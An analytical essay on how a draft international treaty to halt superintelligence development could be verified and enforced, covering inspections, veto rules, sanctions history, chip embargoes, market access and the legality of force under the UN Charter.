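Even if the members could find every cluster of 10,000 chips, that would be enough only as long as a violator needed so many, and better algorithms keep lowering the number. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. The MSADS estimate, which includes post-training, is a roughly tenfold gain. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the chips that could do the work of 10,000 of today's in the same time number:

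chips needed after t years = 10,000 ÷ g^t

| Years from now | Threefold gain each year | Tenfold gain each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3,333 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,111 | 100 |
| 4 | 123 | 1 |

At either rate, the cluster falls below the satellites' limit within the first year. It shrinks to the size of a container in a little over four years at the slower rate and two years at the faster one. More efficient chips would make it smaller still. A treaty might slow the trend, since the MIRI draft restricts the research that drives it, but nobody has measured by how much.

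Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the design that underlies today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving in computing power, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Officials could anticipate a steady decline in the computing power needed and adjust the rules, but a jump would give them little warning, especially if the people who made the discovery kept it secret.

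Officials need to know what a training run of a given size can now produce to judge when to lower a threshold, so the draft lets its technical body test models trained within the permitted limits. Lowering a threshold extends the rules to smaller clusters, which monitors are least able to find, but leaving it unchanged lets developers lawfully train more and more capable models. Runs in the monitored band may use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in one of them is also evidence that somebody has done restricted research.

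### Checking how people use a model

The draft concentrates on training partly because training leaves clearer traces than inference, the use of a finished model to answer users. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange the adjustments they have computed, which creates heavy traffic on the cables between them. Inference can run on a small group of chips that exchanges little data with the rest of the building. With the algorithms of 2025, monitors could install cables slow enough to make large-scale training impractical while still allowing inference. This works less well for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model produces many answers and learns from those that score well, because the chips spend much of their time producing answers, which looks like ordinary inference.

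To detect violations of a rule on deployment, the monitor has to know what people are asking the model to do. Chips do much the same arithmetic whether the model is helping a pharmacist or designing a better training algorithm, so the monitor could tell the difference only by reading the model's inputs and outputs, which would expose medical records and trade secrets. AI companies already scan for users who want to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues are unsure how comprehensive this scanning is or whether it would remain reliable with more capable models.

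The draft avoids much of this difficulty by relying on Scher and colleagues' judgment that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to advance superintelligence substantially. Members could therefore let people keep using them and watch mainly for new training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a model could automate a good part of AI research, a treaty would have to control its use as well.

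That premise looks weaker a year later. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The figure needs some caution because people supervised the work and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Results were less impressive in an outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), in which Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

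So people still seem to supply much of the judgement, while models do a growing share of the labour. Even that is a problem for the draft, because a company could keep within every training limit and use its permitted chips to search for more efficient algorithms, which would lower the number of chips that a violator needs. To prevent this, monitors would have to inspect what the models were working on, at least in laboratories with the skill to use the results. The draft provides for auditors in high-risk organisations, but it was written for a time when they mainly had to watch people.

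### Assurance and espionage

Closer monitoring also exposes more secrets. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. The United States wanted inspectors because seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but the Soviet Union saw them as potential spies.

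In *Proving the Negative*, an article for War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) observes that neither 1963 figure came from a technical expert. Each reflected a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The ban they signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspection. The MIRI draft's ceiling of 20 challenge inspections a year in each country is far above either 1963 figure. AI chips are also kept in buildings that companies and armed forces use for many other purposes.

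Daley draws on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to explain why the type of technology matters. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and have one purpose, so a state can count its rival's from a distance. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector checking which one it makes will see much legitimate industry. A large AI cluster is as easy to spot as a silo but, like a fermenter, has many uses. To verify the size of a training run, an inspector might examine the chips, their connections and the work they are doing. She could also learn from this how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power and which sites support its military.

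Even a narrow report can reveal more than intended. A series of certificates showing that a company kept within its limit might disclose how often it runs experiments. Better AI tools would help monitors spot violations, but would also let them infer more from such records, including those collected years earlier. Daley wants monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from other secrets and let the inspected state check what inspectors collect, keep and pass on. He calls this property filterability, and says that whether it can work against a hostile state is still conjecture.

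Scher and colleagues propose some safeguards for sensitive information. Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from a training site, and sensitive sites can have fewer foreign visitors and more automated checks. Inspectors on a challenge inspection pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. But the technical body must give everything it receives to the United States and China, because the two leading powers need it to reach their own conclusions about each other. If a member such as South Korea or France is inspected, any information the body receives from its laboratories goes to both American and Chinese intelligence. Any filtering would have to happen before the information reached the technical body.

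### A complaint under the MIRI draft

Suppose China suspects the United States of keeping 10,000 undeclared H100s in a former warehouse in Nevada. Under the procedure designed by Scher and colleagues, China notifies the United States, the Director-General and the Executive Council. The United States must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The procedure is modelled on the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for the explanation. Scher and colleagues chose a shorter period because digital projects move fast, and they suggest that even five days may be too long.

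If Beijing is not satisfied with the answer, it can take the matter to the council. The council may ask the technical body for documents, hold closed meetings with experts or call a challenge inspection. If it calls an inspection, the United States must open the site within 24 hours. Until the site opens, foreign officials may watch the building and search people and vehicles leaving it. Beijing and Washington must both approve the inspectors.

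A state could request a challenge inspection immediately, without waiting for an explanation, and inspectors could be inside as early as the sixth day. But the draft sets no deadline for the council to decide, and the consensus rule lets the United States block the inspection. Even if an inspection took place, a formal finding of violation would also need American consent. China would have the same power if it were accused, and either country could shield an ally.

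The veto matters less at declared sites, where inspectors are already present. Challenge inspections are for undeclared sites, so the procedure is weakest where violations are hardest to detect.

Beijing might treat the refusal itself as evidence. Baker and colleagues note that a state's failure to cooperate can support a presumption of guilt, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation, or that a treaty can make it a separate offence. How much a refusal proves depends on how often innocent governments refuse. Suppose Beijing begins with a 10 percent suspicion, and that a guilty government would refuse nine times out of ten. If an innocent one would refuse three times in ten to protect its secrets, then by Bayes' rule:

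probability of guilt after a refusal = (0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25 percent

That is too weak a basis for sanctions. But if inspectors could protect secrets so well that innocent governments refused only one time in twenty, the probability would rise to 67 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a further benefit of the filtering Daley wants. It would leave a cheat with fewer plausible excuses, as well as making governments readier to accept inspections.

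### Rules that turn the veto round

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections without the inspected state's consent. When one member requests an inspection of another, it goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. The inspected state can still protect sensitive equipment, and it has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site.

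Scher and colleagues borrowed the name and general idea of challenge inspections from this treaty, but not its voting rule, which excludes the accuser and the accused. In a council of two, that rule would leave nobody to vote. They could enlarge the council, or let an inspection proceed unless both members objected. Under the second option, either power could inspect the other at will, up to the annual limit. Governments that fear espionage would probably demand a much lower limit, which would revive the quarrel of 1963.

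A better voting rule does not ensure that any member will request an inspection. By 2025 no member had requested a challenge inspection under the Convention, although several had accused others of violations. A government that requests one may have to reveal how it learned of the site, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. It may also expect to face a request in return.

Once a violation is established, states must decide whether it has consequences. The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers kept a veto from blocking sanctions at this stage. The Security Council had lifted its sanctions on Iran under the deal, but any participant could trigger a procedure called snapback by notifying the council of significant non-performance by Iran. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent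 member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not protect Iran with their vetoes, whereas under the normal rules they could have blocked new sanctions.

On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany began the procedure to restore UN sanctions on Iran. On 19 September, a Security Council resolution to continue sanctions relief got only four of the nine votes it needed, so nobody had to use a veto. A week later the council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay. Iran, Russia and China denied that restoring the sanctions was lawful. The sanctions returned on schedule at the end of the month, but not everyone accepted that Iran was in breach or that the three European governments were entitled to act.

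An AI treaty could adopt a similar rule, under which a complaint would suspend chip deliveries to the accused state after a fixed period unless the council decided otherwise. A false accusation could then do a lot of damage, so the accuser would need to present evidence and face a penalty for abusing the rule. The great powers accepted snapback in a deal that restricted Iran, but it would be much harder to get the United States and China to accept a rule that either could use against the other. Snapback's 30-day waiting period would also be long for a rule about computer chips.

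### How much warning the members would get

How fast the procedure has to be depends on the size of the violator's cluster. An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second in the number format that the draft uses as its standard. Utilisation is the share of this speed that a training run achieves in practice, and 40 percent is a reasonable assumption:

training time in seconds = training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4)

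The table applies this to the Strict Threshold and to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a rough figure for the largest runs of 2025:

| H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Chance of finding an undeclared site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 5 months | Good, as it is difficult to hide |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 4 years | Good by satellite, unless the owner conceals it |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 40 years | Poor from outside |
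| 100 | 10 months | 400 years | Very poor from outside |
| 16 | 5 years | 2,500 years | Legal without declaration |

The times Scher and colleagues give are two and a half times shorter, because they assume 50 percent utilisation and a less precise number format in which the chip works twice as fast. With either set of assumptions, a site with 10,000 chips would cross the legal limit before the accused government had to explain itself. With 1,000 chips, the run would take about as long as the notice period for snapback sanctions on Iran.

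The legal limit is far below the frontier, so after three days the cheat would probably have a weaker model than some that anyone can download. Matching the largest training runs of 2025 would take four years on the same chips. Crossing the limit is still evidence of what a government is prepared to do, and it comes while the other members have time to respond. If they confuse crossing the limit with reaching the frontier, they may rush into a dangerous response to a small violation. They may also relax because the frontier is years away, even though several things could shorten that time.

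A violator could find better algorithms before it started training. At the threefold annual rate of progress, two years of research would cut the four-year run to about five months. For most of that time, the violator would have only a group of researchers with a modest number of chips, and no large run to detect.

A developer could also start from an existing model. With 10,000 H100s, it would reach the draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in seven hours. A cluster of 16 H100s, which its owner would not have to declare, would reach the limit in about six months if the model fitted in its memory. The limit on cluster size therefore does much more to prevent illegal training from scratch than illegal changes to an existing model.

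A higher limit would make violations easier to catch. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals with limits of 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, including a 2025 plan by Miotti and colleagues whose limit is a thousand times higher than the one in his 2023 treaty. A violator with 10,000 H100s would need eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. It would want at least 100,000 to finish within a year, and a site of that size is hard to hide. But a limit of 10^27 would permit runs twice as large as the biggest of 2025, and Scher and colleagues set their low limit to avoid that risk.

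All these times are for a state that cheats in secret. A government could instead expel the inspectors and take over its declared data centres, which would immediately give it far more computing power unless others could shut off the chips remotely. If it could make a million H100-equivalents work together, it would reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips to prevent this, since a violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, and instead gave the council power to cap chip production. Other governments would not need satellites or a panel of inspectors to establish an open violation, but they would have only those two weeks to stop it.

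## Sanctions and other penalties short of force

A government that expelled its inspectors could finish a large training run before most sanctions hurt it. Treaty members have time for economic pressure against slower violations and against states that refuse to join. Scher and colleagues want members to try this pressure before they consider sabotage or air strikes, except in an emergency.

### The penalty ladder

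The penalties run roughly from mild to severe:

| Penalty | Cost to the violator | Cost to the states imposing it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | Slower work, more secrets exposed | Inspectors' time |
| Surrender of hardware | Immediate loss of computing power | Storing and guarding the chips |
| Visa bans | Officials and researchers cannot travel | Fewer foreign students and specialists |
| Asset freezes | Loss of access to money and property abroad | Banks lose business, and other governments may move their savings elsewhere |
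| Denial of chips and chipmaking equipment | No replacement or expansion of data centres | Lost sales, and a stronger rival industry later |
| General trade sanctions | Losses across the whole economy | Lost trade, higher prices and retaliation |

The damage depends on the case. Giving up 10,000 H100 chips would hurt a government far more than a few visa bans would, since the chips would be worth about $310 million at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each.

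Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council can demand extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware once it has found a violation, and it can call for sanctions. The United States and China can veto these measures, but not another government's own visa bans or trade restrictions, so the mildest penalties are the hardest to impose on the two leading powers. For example, China would need American agreement to send more inspectors to the United States, but it could stop buying American soybeans immediately.

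The draft does not match penalties to offences. A drafter could add a schedule that punished a late declaration with more inspections, a hidden cluster with its surrender and a pause in chip deliveries, and an illegal training run with a full embargo. The members would then have less to argue about in a crisis. A schedule would also give a violator a reason to stop, since a government that expects an embargo just for hiding chips has little reason not to train a model with them.

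A sanctioned government also needs to know how to get the sanctions lifted. The Cato Institute (2019), a libertarian think tank sceptical of sanctions, recommends setting clear conditions that the target's leaders could accept politically, and lifting the sanctions as soon as the target meets them. The MIRI draft requires a state that sabotages or attacks AI facilities to publish the conditions under which it will stop. The draft has no such rule for sanctions, but a drafter could easily add one.

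### When a penalty deters

As in any prisoner's dilemma, the expected penalty must exceed the gain from cheating. If p is the chance that a penalty follows, L the loss it would cause and G the gain from the violation, the penalty deters when:

p × L > G

If p is 30 percent, L must be more than G ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3 times the gain. A government that expected to gain $10 billion by cheating would have to fear a loss of more than $33 billion.

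A 30 percent chance of punishment is not an especially pessimistic estimate. The other members have to detect the violation, agree that it happened and then act, and it is uncertain how many allies would join in. If each step has a two-thirds chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 8/27, or just under 30 percent. If better inspections made detection certain, the chance would rise to 44 percent, and a loss of 2.25 times the gain would be enough to deter the violation.

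A penalty can take away only what the violator still has. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so a threat to cut them off would deter China less than it would deter a country that can buy them freely. Under the MIRI draft, members would normally be allowed to sell AI chips to one another. If China joined, it would gain access that it could later lose as a penalty for cheating.

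The condition fails when success would put the violator beyond punishment. Suppose a government thinks a forbidden project has a chance q of producing superintelligence that it can control, giving it a lasting superiority worth D. If the project succeeds, nobody can punish it. If the project fails, a penalty follows with chance p. The others can deter it only if:

p × (1 − q) × L > q × D

If D, the value of lasting superiority, is 100 and p is 30 percent, the loss must exceed 37 when the government gives its project a 10 percent chance of success. At 50 percent the loss must exceed 333. At 90 percent it must exceed 3,000, which is thirty times the value of lasting superiority and more than any trade sanction could inflict.

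The members can still lower q by taking away what the project needs. If they cut the chance of success from 50 to 10 percent, the loss required for deterrence falls to a ninth. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, separates economic sanctions, which hurt a country to make its government give in, from economic warfare, which weakens its ability to fight. Refusing to sell AI chips is a strategic embargo, a form of economic warfare that withholds particular goods to prevent or delay a military advance. It can work even if the government never changes its mind, so it should be judged by how much computing power the target loses, not by how much poorer its people become.

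### How often sanctions have worked

Governments use sanctions far more than they once did. Hufbauer and Jung (2020), in *What's new in economic sanctions?*, report that about 20 cases were under way in 1960 and 170 in 2014. Researchers disagree about how often sanctions succeed.

The best-known count of successful sanctions is by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. In 1990 they listed 115 episodes since 1914 and judged 40 of them successful, a rate they put at 34 percent. They gave each episode a mark from 1 to 4 for how far the target had met the demand and another for how much sanctions had contributed, and counted it as a success if the two marks multiplied to 9 or more. Pleasing voters at home did not count as success, and an essay in Cato Unbound on their method gives the example of President Reagan's symbolic sanctions after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner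 in 1983.

Pape re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only 5. He concluded that the direct or indirect use of force had settled 18 of the others. In 8 he found no evidence that the target had made the concession. Another 6 were not economic sanctions by his definition, which excludes trade disputes, and 3 were unclear. His recount lowers the success rate to about 4 percent.

The two counts differ mainly because they use different standards for success. Hufbauer's team asked whether sanctions had made a substantial contribution, and Pape asked whether they had worked without force. If a country gives way under both an embargo and a military threat, the episode can meet the first standard but not the second. Hufbauer's team and Pape plainly disagree about what happened only in the 8 cases without a concession.

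The MIRI draft keeps force in reserve, so Hufbauer's figure is probably the better guide to how well its sanctions would work against a small or medium-sized state. Pape's figure is the better guide when the governments imposing sanctions could not credibly threaten force, as with Brazil or the Netherlands in a dispute with the United States.

Later summaries are closer to Hufbauer's findings. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) extended the analysis to 174 episodes. CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019) reports an academic consensus that conventional trade and financial sanctions bring some meaningful change in behaviour about 40 percent of the time. Most targeted sanctions, such as bans on luxury goods or on trade with one industry, do so only about 20 percent of the time. Unilateral sanctions have a lower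 success rate still, achieving their goals in 13 percent of cases according to a Peterson Institute for International Economics study cited by the Cato Institute.

Pape gives several reasons why sanctions have failed. Nationalism makes people willing to suffer for what they see as their country's interest. A competent government can find substitutes for the missing goods, and even an unpopular government can shift the hardship onto its opponents. A state with a secret AI project could give it first claim on scarce chips and electricity, so the project would be the last part of the economy affected.

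Lists of sanctions episodes leave out governments that keep a rule because they fear sanctions. Most of the governments on these lists had already decided to take the risk. Sanctions may therefore deter more violations than the success rates suggest, although nobody can count the violations they deter.

Sanctions had different results in the two best-known nuclear cases. CNAS counts the financial sanctions that preceded the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran as a success. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons under UN sanctions, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge were not enough to stop it. Iran wanted to sell its oil and use foreign banks again, whereas North Korea had much less trade to lose and its leaders thought the bomb essential to their survival. Governments may come to see superintelligence as essential to their survival too.

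### Trade as a reason to join

Members can also make trade depend on joining the treaty, so that a state loses trade by staying out even though it has broken no promise. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 did this for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Parties stopped importing the chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also banned imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-party could avoid these restrictions by showing that it kept to the same limits as the parties.

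The parties to the Montreal Protocol considered a further ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible, since a finished circuit board carries little evidence of how it was cleaned. An AI treaty would face a similar problem. Officials can stop a shipment of chips or block an online service that runs a prohibited model, but they could not tell by examining a new drug that such a model had helped design it.

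By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol. Its restrictions on trade with non-members probably helped, but it is hard to say how much, because developing countries also had ten extra years to comply and a fund to help them pay for it, and industry found affordable substitutes for CFCs. Frontier AI has no obvious substitute that a treaty could offer a reluctant government.

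The economist William Nordhaus modelled a more general version in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club keep the price of carbon emissions above an agreed minimum and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and let each one join or leave according to its own economic interest. He tested carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton with tariffs from zero to 10 percent. Without a tariff, no club that made large emissions cuts was stable, because each region did better by leaving the effort to others. At the two lower carbon prices, a tariff of a few percent brought in most regions. At $100 a ton, even a 10 percent tariff was too low to keep a large club stable.

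A tariff works in the model when it costs an outsider more than joining would. As a rough example, if a country's exports to the club are worth 20 percent of its national income, a 5 percent tariff costs it at most about 1 percent of that income. That might persuade a government with no frontier developers, which gives up little by joining. It would not persuade one that expected AI to make its economy 10 percent larger, let alone one that hoped for military superiority.

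Another advantage of Nordhaus's tariff is that a small tariff can leave the countries that impose it slightly better off, because foreign sellers absorb part of it, so those countries have little reason to stop collecting it. This advantage is hard to copy, since an embargo on chips costs the sellers money from the first day. Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and he wanted trade law changed to forbid them to.

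The MIRI draft is closer to the Montreal Protocol than to a climate club. Members would normally refuse to sell non-parties AI chips or the equipment for making them, and would need permission to sell them other advanced chips, including those in modern phones. Outsiders could still rent AI chips in member countries over the internet, under monitoring, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could withdraw this access too. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, three include export controls on AI chips, two include them on chipmaking equipment, and only the MIRI draft mentions restricting outsiders' use of rented chips.

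### Chips as leverage

An embargo on chips is a strong threat because the buyer has so few other suppliers. TSMC also dominates the packaging that joins processors to their memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative at a similar scale. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) argue that ASML's machines give Europe great leverage in what people usually describe as a contest between the United States and China.

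An embargo takes time to work, because the target keeps the chips it already has. Scher and colleagues say that AI chips usually last only a few years. If each year a fifth of them wore out and better algorithms tripled what the rest could do, the target's effective computing power would still multiply by 2.4 each year (0.8 × 3). An embargo would therefore slow the growth of the target's computing power but not stop it. It is most useful against a state that has not yet built its data centres.

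If a state already has the chips, the members would need a way to switch them off. The MIRI draft allows for devices that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely if it could no longer verify their use. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that engineers would need two to five years to make such devices secure against a capable state trying to avoid being caught. The American and Chinese vetoes would apply here too.

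Sellers bear much of the cost of an embargo. An article from Bond University in Australia estimates that the Netherlands has lost billions of dollars in sales to China by going along with American export controls. It adds that the Dutch accepted this loss because they considered the United States a reliable partner, and that erratic American trade policy has strained that assumption.

Each use of this leverage also gives the target a reason to escape it. ORF Middle East, citing Reuters, reports that by December 2025 China had built a prototype of the extreme ultraviolet machine that only ASML sells. The prototype was not yet commercially viable, and ASML took more than a decade to go from its first prototypes to machines for mass production. Chinese engineers may need less time because they know the method works and can study older ASML machines. Some participants in a discussion reported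 by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) worried that if ASML stopped servicing its older machines in China, their owners would be free to take them apart and copy them.

So the leverage may last for several years, but a drafter should not count on it for the decades that a halt might take. The MIRI draft includes a rule that is meant to prolong it: a member could sell chipmaking equipment, even to another member, only if the whole council agreed. Equipment is restricted this way because a chip factory stays useful for much longer than the chips it makes. Scher and colleagues particularly fear that a state might join, build its own supply chain and then leave. But under this rule China would also have to accept lasting dependence on foreign suppliers, which its government has spent years trying to end.

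### Conditional access to markets

Countries that make neither chips nor frontier models still have customers that AI companies want. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr have proposed that middle powers use access to those customers as leverage, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union would open their combined markets only to companies that met common safety requirements, including mandatory testing before a model's release and independent audits. The countries would also pool money for safety research, share testing facilities and set up a common system for reporting incidents. LaForge and Orr want them to have an agenda ready for the Geneva summit in June 2027.

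The penalty would fall on companies, so middle powers could impose it without accusing the United States or China. But like any rule on deployment, it would affect training only indirectly, since a developer could still train a dangerous model and keep it for its own research. To address this, the middle powers would have to shut out any company that broke the training limits anywhere, and auditors would need access to laboratories in the United States and China.

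A country that shuts out a company also loses that company's products, and the US government can cut off other countries' access too. In June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign use of its most advanced model, Mythos, less than two weeks after the company had extended access to fifteen partner countries. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) reports that the government also barred OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6, and later lifted both restrictions.

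The article uses the term "frontier premium" for the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives, which largely determines who would suffer more from a closed market. A country can shut out a frontier company when the gap is small, because a free model is nearly as good, but if the gap is large, the country's own firms and hospitals will press the government to let the better model in. Denying market access is therefore weakest as a penalty when one company is far ahead, which is also when other countries would most want to restrain it.

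That helps explain why analysts disagree about the strategy. Winter-Levy thinks a place at a chokepoint in the supply chain is valuable in almost every future. Features and Targets' *Challenges to Chokepoints* finds such strategies sensible on paper but notes that nobody has tested how much leverage they would give middle powers. Brookings wants a modest collective effort that preserves choice and bargaining power. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, urges safety advocates to focus on middle powers' national interests instead of global governance.

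The proposal would be most convincing as a joint rule that required little of companies. A single country that demanded audits might lose access to the product, but few companies would give up the European, Indian and Japanese markets together to avoid a safety test. They would be more willing to leave if staying meant they had to stop training larger models. Countries could probably use market access to secure tests and incident reports well before they could use it to secure a halt in training.

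### Penalising the United States or China

Either of the two leading powers can seriously harm a country that sanctions it. CEPA notes that the United States depends on China for pharmaceuticals, chemicals and machine tools, and that China has already retaliated against Europe, which has less economic weight. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on exports of rare-earth minerals, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks the United States and China agreed to a truce in which each suspended some of its measures. Each had found the other's restrictions too painful to ignore. This is encouraging for mutual deterrence, but less so for a penalty that might have to stay in place for years.

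Sanctioning the United States would be harder still for its allies, which also rely on its protection. The United States claims authority under its export rules over many foreign products made with American technology, and ASML's most advanced machines use light sources built in San Diego. If the Dutch government stopped sales to American chipmakers, the American government could stop ASML from building machines for anyone.

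The allies might accept these costs if they believed that an American project threatened their survival. A government that thinks the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent has reason to bear a deep recession to prevent it, but it would not give up even a good trade deal over a risk it considered negligible. Evidence about the dangers of AI would therefore affect both how tempted a country was to violate the agreement and how far others would go to punish a violation.

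The research group Forethought considers a bargain in which allies keep supplying the United States with chips in return for access to its frontier models. It warns that after building superintelligence, the United States might no longer need the chips and could break the agreement. Forethought therefore suggests that at a late stage, once governments understand the stakes, the allies should demand kill switches on American data centres. They could then destroy the centres if Washington withdrew access.

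Unlike a trade sanction, such a penalty would not depend on who was economically stronger when the promise was broken. But the United States would have to accept the switches while it still needed its allies' chips. It might also disable the switches later, as with the shared off-switches in MSADS. The allies would have to use them before superintelligence made American retaliation impossible to resist.

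## Using force as a last resort

If sanctions fail and nobody can switch off the violator's chips, the other members can still try to wreck the training run, the chips or the power supply. Article XII of the MIRI draft sets out when they may do so. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave the threat of force unspoken, but they put it in writing because they think their agreement depends on it.

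### What Article XII allows

A party may take Protective Actions when it has credible evidence that a state or group is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or intends to do so imminently. The Executive Council can recommend action after it finds a violation, but parties do not have to wait for the council. Each party judges the evidence for itself, and the article does not define "credible". In 2003 the American and British governments presented what they called strong evidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion, their own inspectors found no stockpiles.

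The draft assumes the worst of anyone who exceeds the training limits, so evidence of an illegal training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, half the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, would be enough to justify force as a last resort.

The action must also be necessary and proportionate. In the law of self-defence, necessity depends on whether the victim has any reasonably available alternative to armed force (Roscini 2026, *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*). Under the MIRI draft, a party should first try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in emergencies. Proportionality would restrain the attacker less, because almost any attack seems small compared with human extinction. Drafters who want a firmer limit could require the least destructive method likely to stop the training run. For example, cutting the power lines to a data centre might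 work as well as bombing it.

The permitted methods range from cyber sabotage to seizing chips to military strikes on hardware. The attacker may not use them as a pretext for taking territory, changing a government or acquiring resources. It must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which leaves much to its judgement. On 1 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility. Millennium Post's *Future of Warfare* reports that millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi woke the next day unable to pay for a taxi or check their bank balance. Replacing damaged transformers and cooling systems may also take months, according to Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres*.

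The attacker must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, at the start or as soon as security permits. This requirement suits an air strike better than a computer virus, because a government that hopes to reuse the virus will always have a security reason to wait. The attack must end when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped, when the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed its chips, or when the attacker decides that the threat has passed.

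The other parties promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation or respond to it with reprisals or sanctions. A target that is also a party has made the same promise, but it can deny that the attack was measured. The council reviews every action afterwards and can penalise a party that attacked unnecessarily or hit the wrong target, though the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself.

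A related text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has almost the same article on force but avoids that veto. Its council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, and decides by majority. The draft appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Its drafters describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law" and offer the text as an illustration. Their caution matters because Article XII relies on the legal claim that a state's right to defend itself may cover pre-emptive attacks on AI projects.

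### What the UN Charter permits

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, with two exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force under Chapter VII, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. A state that defends itself must immediately report its actions to the Council. Under Article 103, a member's duties under the Charter prevail over conflicting duties under any other treaty. The parties to an AI treaty therefore cannot make an unlawful attack lawful by agreeing not to call it aggression.

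| | Article XII of the MIRI draft | The Charter and customary law |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Credible evidence of work on superintelligence, or of an imminent intention to start | An armed attack or, on a wider view, an imminent one |
| Who decides | Any party | The state under attack, or the Security Council |
| Reporting | Public statement, possibly delayed | Immediate report to the Security Council |
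| End of the action | Certification, surrender of the chips, or the attacker's decision | When defence is no longer necessary, or the Security Council has taken over |
| Response by the target | No reprisals against a measured action | Self-defence against an unlawful armed attack |

The National's *When does a cyber attack count as an act of war?* (2026) ranks wrongs by severity, based on the International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling on American support for rebels in Nicaragua. From least to most serious, they are: violations of sovereignty, unlawful interference, the use of force, and armed attack, which is a grave form of force. Only an armed attack entitles the victim to fight back. The ranking does not depend on the method used, so a cyber operation that blacks out a city in winter can rank with a missile strike. Data theft and espionage rank lower.

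This classification makes it harder to treat sabotage as a mild first step. The National counts the Stuxnet virus, which broke Iranian centrifuges, as an armed attack. On that view, a virus that burned out a data centre could give the centre's owner a right to respond with force. A virus that only corrupted the numbers in a training run would probably fall below the threshold. If the target had broken the treaty, other members might defend such a virus as a countermeasure. International law tolerates countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts, as a response to an earlier wrong, provided they do not involve force.

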